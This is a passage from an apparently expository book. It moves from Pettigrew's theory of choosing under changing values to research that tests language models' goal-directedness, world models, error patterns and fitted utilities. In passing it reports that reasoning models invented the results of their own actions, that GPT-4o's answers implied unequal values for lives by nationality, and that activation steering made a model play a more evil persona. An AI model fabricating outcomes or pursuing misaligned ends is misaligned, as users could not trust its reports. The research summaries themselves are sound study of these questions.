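She should join the police only if her present values have a weight below about 12 per cent. The method also applies to Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it she will wish she had. Suppose the novel is worth 70 by her present standards and 40 by the higher ones, and not writing it is worth 50 by either. With equal weights, writing is worth 55, so she should write it.

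Pettigrew distinguishes Aneri's values at each time from the utilities she should use to decide, which combine those values. He draws this distinction because he takes utilities to measure something real in her mind. He agrees that if utilities only summarised her preferences between actions, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, her present utilities would already include however much she cares about her later values, and she would have nothing left to average.

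Averaging also requires a common scale for different selves' utilities, but we can rescale each self's utilities, as we did the traveller's. If we double the utilities Aneri would acquire in the police, the 64 becomes 128. With equal weights, police work is then worth 79 instead of 47, and she should join. Pettigrew considers several ways to fix a common scale, but the utilities alone do not determine one.

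As with the traveller's β, we can use the weight to predict choices only if we hold it fixed from one choice to the next. If Aneri takes the conservation job, her present values must have a weight of at least 12 per cent. Suppose she later gets another offer, worth 30 by her present values and 61 by those it would give her. She should refuse it, because accepting would require her present values to have a weight of about 3 per cent or less. Pettigrew means his theory as advice, so Aneri would not refute it by accepting. But the advice is useful only if she can settle the weight without first deciding which job she wants.

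She also has to know roughly what she might come to value. Aneri can ask police officers, but Erdős and Turán could not have asked anyone how much they would come to care about Furstenberg's question, or listed an answer to it as a possible outcome. They could still have assigned a probability to a broader description, such as "this problem leads to methods that other mathematicians want". An optimising model built on such descriptions might predict which problems mathematicians choose to work on, but not what they will be trying to find out 40 years later.

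## What tests show about the goals of language models

A mathematician can say at least roughly what she is trying to find out, but it is unclear whether a language model is trying to do anything. Developers train it first to predict how texts continue and then to follow instructions. A user who tells it to build a tower of blocks gives it an end, much as the engineer did for the mail sorter. Researchers have tested how fully models pursue such ends, and whether they also have preferences that nobody gave them. New models appear every few months, so each result holds only for the models tested.

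### Unwilling or unable

A model that builds a poor tower may lack the skill to build a better one, or it may have the skill and not use it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure we applied to the mouse, doesn't separate the two, because a clumsy agent doing its best gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

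goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return within its abilities − random return).

The return is the total reward, here the height of the tower in centimetres. Suppose that random choices give 14 on average, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it achieves 17. Its score is

(17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75.

A perfect builder might reach 19 centimetres, but the last centimetre is beyond this model's abilities, so missing it doesn't lower its score. A less able model that can reach only 16 centimetres scores 1 if it does so. The standard resembles bounded optimality, except that the observer estimates the agent's limits from its behaviour.

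To estimate them, Everitt and colleagues test the parts of a task separately. In the simplest task, the model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only has to find the height of one block. The researchers add the errors from that test to the true heights in the tower task, see which two blocks would then look tallest, and average the results over 10,000 simulations.

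In a second task, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while one move in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the last task, it has to do all of this with blocks of unknown height.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Neither built perfect towers in the third task, but both scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. The GPT-4 models built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others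 in the larger task, so their scores were lower.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued the task without taking more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which no block exceeded. A single reading of a 9 cm block has a typical error of 0.9 cm, and averaging nine readings would reduce this to 0.3 cm.

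Taking fewer measurements can make sense, because another reading, like another of the chess program's searches, is useful only if it might change the choice that follows. But the task set no limit on measurements, and most models failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. Long conversations can make models perform worse, so to check whether length explained the shortfall, the researchers had the Gemini models do the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall.

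Another explanation is that training has given the models other ends, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early may then be compromising between two ends, and calling it "unwilling" would be misleading. Everitt and colleagues accept this, since their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

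The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks. The researchers also had to exclude models trained to reason at length, because they often invented the results of their own actions.

### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 2025, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so it did not need to gather information. The table shows how many of its moves lay on a shortest route.

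| Grid | Optimal moves |
|---|---|
| 7 squares wide | 97.3% |
| 11 squares wide | 84.1% |
| 15 squares wide | 78.7% |
| No inner walls | 100% |
| Moderate walls (density 0.4) | 88.9% |
| Full maze | 66.6% |

The first three rows average over all wall densities, and the others average over all grid sizes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This supports the view that the model responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

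The researchers then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time.

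Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training texts that keys bring progress in games. If so, it resembles the overtrained rats, which kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. But the prompt explained what the key was, so the model may have inferred that the key mattered. Telling the model in the prompt that the key was useless could help distinguish a habit from a reasonable misunderstanding.

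### Looking for the map

A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief about where the walls are. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the language model's internal numbers. The main probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average, but it recovered the walls poorly.

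The researchers then calculated which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been accurate. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from weak pursuit of the goal. This figure is hard to interpret, because in open areas two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also generally fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

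Other probes predicted the model's upcoming moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map became harder to decode after reasoning, perhaps because the model no longer needed as much of it.

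These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal numbers in every layer at once. Altering single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

### What success reveals about the world

Probes have to be trained on a particular model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The agent's world has finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. An observer sets the agent goals with up to n steps, including goals that it can meet in either of two ways. If the agent's chance of meeting each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the observer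 can estimate the probabilities of moving between states from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a gate with an unknown probability. The observer tells the agent to press it ten times, but first asks it to bet on whether the gate will open more than five times. He then repeats the question with six instead of five. If an agent that always makes the better bet chooses "more than five" and then "six or fewer", the probability must lie between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 presses, the observer could narrow the range to a width of about 0.01.

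In general, if P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, this is 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and 0.03 when it can handle 501. The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next moment, because such an agent just has to pick the action most likely to work, and that choice need not reveal how likely the action is to work.

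Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but a similar method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would qualify. To recover the information, an observer must know which goal the agent is pursuing. Ng and Russell inferred an agent's reward from its behaviour in a known world. Richens and colleagues infer the world from the agent's behaviour and known goals, so an observer who knows neither the world nor the goal can't use either method alone. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because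 an agent can pursue the goals it is given without having one.

### Consistent and random mistakes

If an agent perfectly optimised the wrong end, we would expect its mistakes to lean the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, the two kinds of error we met when estimating the value of a garden:

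error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model gives each of two answers half the time.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 12 and 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
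| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The perfect optimiser of a wrong end belongs in the first row. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". (For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar formula for probabilities.)

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, were tested on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning is often a sign of a hard question, but the pattern also appeared when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about the same question. Its errors were then more random, although it was about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced this share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

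Among the Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer mistakes on both. Variance's share can rise while total error falls if bias² shrinks faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error falls from 18 to 5 and variance's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

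In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they improved more at locating the lowest point than at approaching it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited. A model that gives different wrong answers to a hard physics question may be aiming at the right answer every time and guessing because it lacks the relevant knowledge. An agent can also pursue one end by different means, like a chess player who changes her openings but always plays to win.

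The researchers think the training target in these tasks matched what the developers intended, so the tests could not have shown a model steadily pursuing a badly chosen target. Where the target and the intention differ, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. They did not investigate what causes the randomness, and they note that bias has no clear meaning for open-ended questions without a right answer.

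### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for ends that nobody had set. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented pairs in both orders and fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility fluctuates around an average μ, with a typical spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

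P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x 76 per cent of the time.

This function predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60 per cent of cases. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan.

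Critics have questioned what forced choices reveal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality when it answered on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked them when the midpoint was removed. Mazeika and colleagues' method leaves some room for indifference, because it averages over both orders of the options, which gives a model that always picks the first option a probability of one half. But the method can still turn a slight preference into a striking exchange rate.

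To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve in which the utility of saving N lives is a × ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, b is 0.23 higher for Japan, and all the spreads are 1. The model then chooses one life in Japan over one in the United States only 56 per cent of the time. But saving ten American lives has a utility only 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 higher than saving one, so the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. Here, the rate mainly reflects how little the number of lives affects the model's answers.

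*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that a model answering with one token, a word or part of a word, gives each option a score and applies the softmax rule to the scores. This is an advantage over studying human choices, because the rule describes the last step of the model's actual process but is only a modelling assumption for people. The study found that several models' choices were coherent about economic content but also varied with features that should make no economic difference. As a check, the researchers trained an open model to have a known attitude to risk, and their method recovered that attitude from new choices. The results concern the answers models give before they reason.

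Interpreting the scores as utilities still requires an assumption about mistakes, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models preferences and errors together. It assumes that a language model follows the softmax rule but sometimes picks an option at random. The researchers used fifteen choice tests to check whether a model's choices fit the preferences inferred from its strategic interactions, where the outcome also depends on what others do.

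*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of how much another person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who studied models' own rankings of outcomes, but it shows that coherent answers to one kind of question don't guarantee coherent answers to another.

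### Whether models work for what they choose

If a utility function describes an agent's ends, it should predict behaviour beyond the choices it was fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, all from 2026. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out for testing.

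The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which. Further comparisons changed other parts of the prompt. A win rate of 50 per cent means the change made no difference.

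| Change to the prompt | Win rate for the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could detect it, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve the models' work. The models answer paired questions as if they were maximising the fitted utilities, but those utilities do not predict their effort.

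This doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a sponsor she likes and one she only tolerates, and developers may have trained the models to do the same. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. They did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that an outcome can affect effort, but developers had probably trained them to avoid those causes.

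Preferences between tasks may have more effect on behaviour, because choosing a task is part of doing it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate work, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of these preferences, such as the preference for leisure.

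Even a stable preference may belong to a role the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B will choose. When the researchers had a model play an evil character and shifted its activations in the direction the probe associates with preferred tasks, the model became more evil. The probe therefore seems to detect what the current character favours. Changing the character with a line of text may also change the model's apparent preferences, so a claim about the model's ends has to specify the character.
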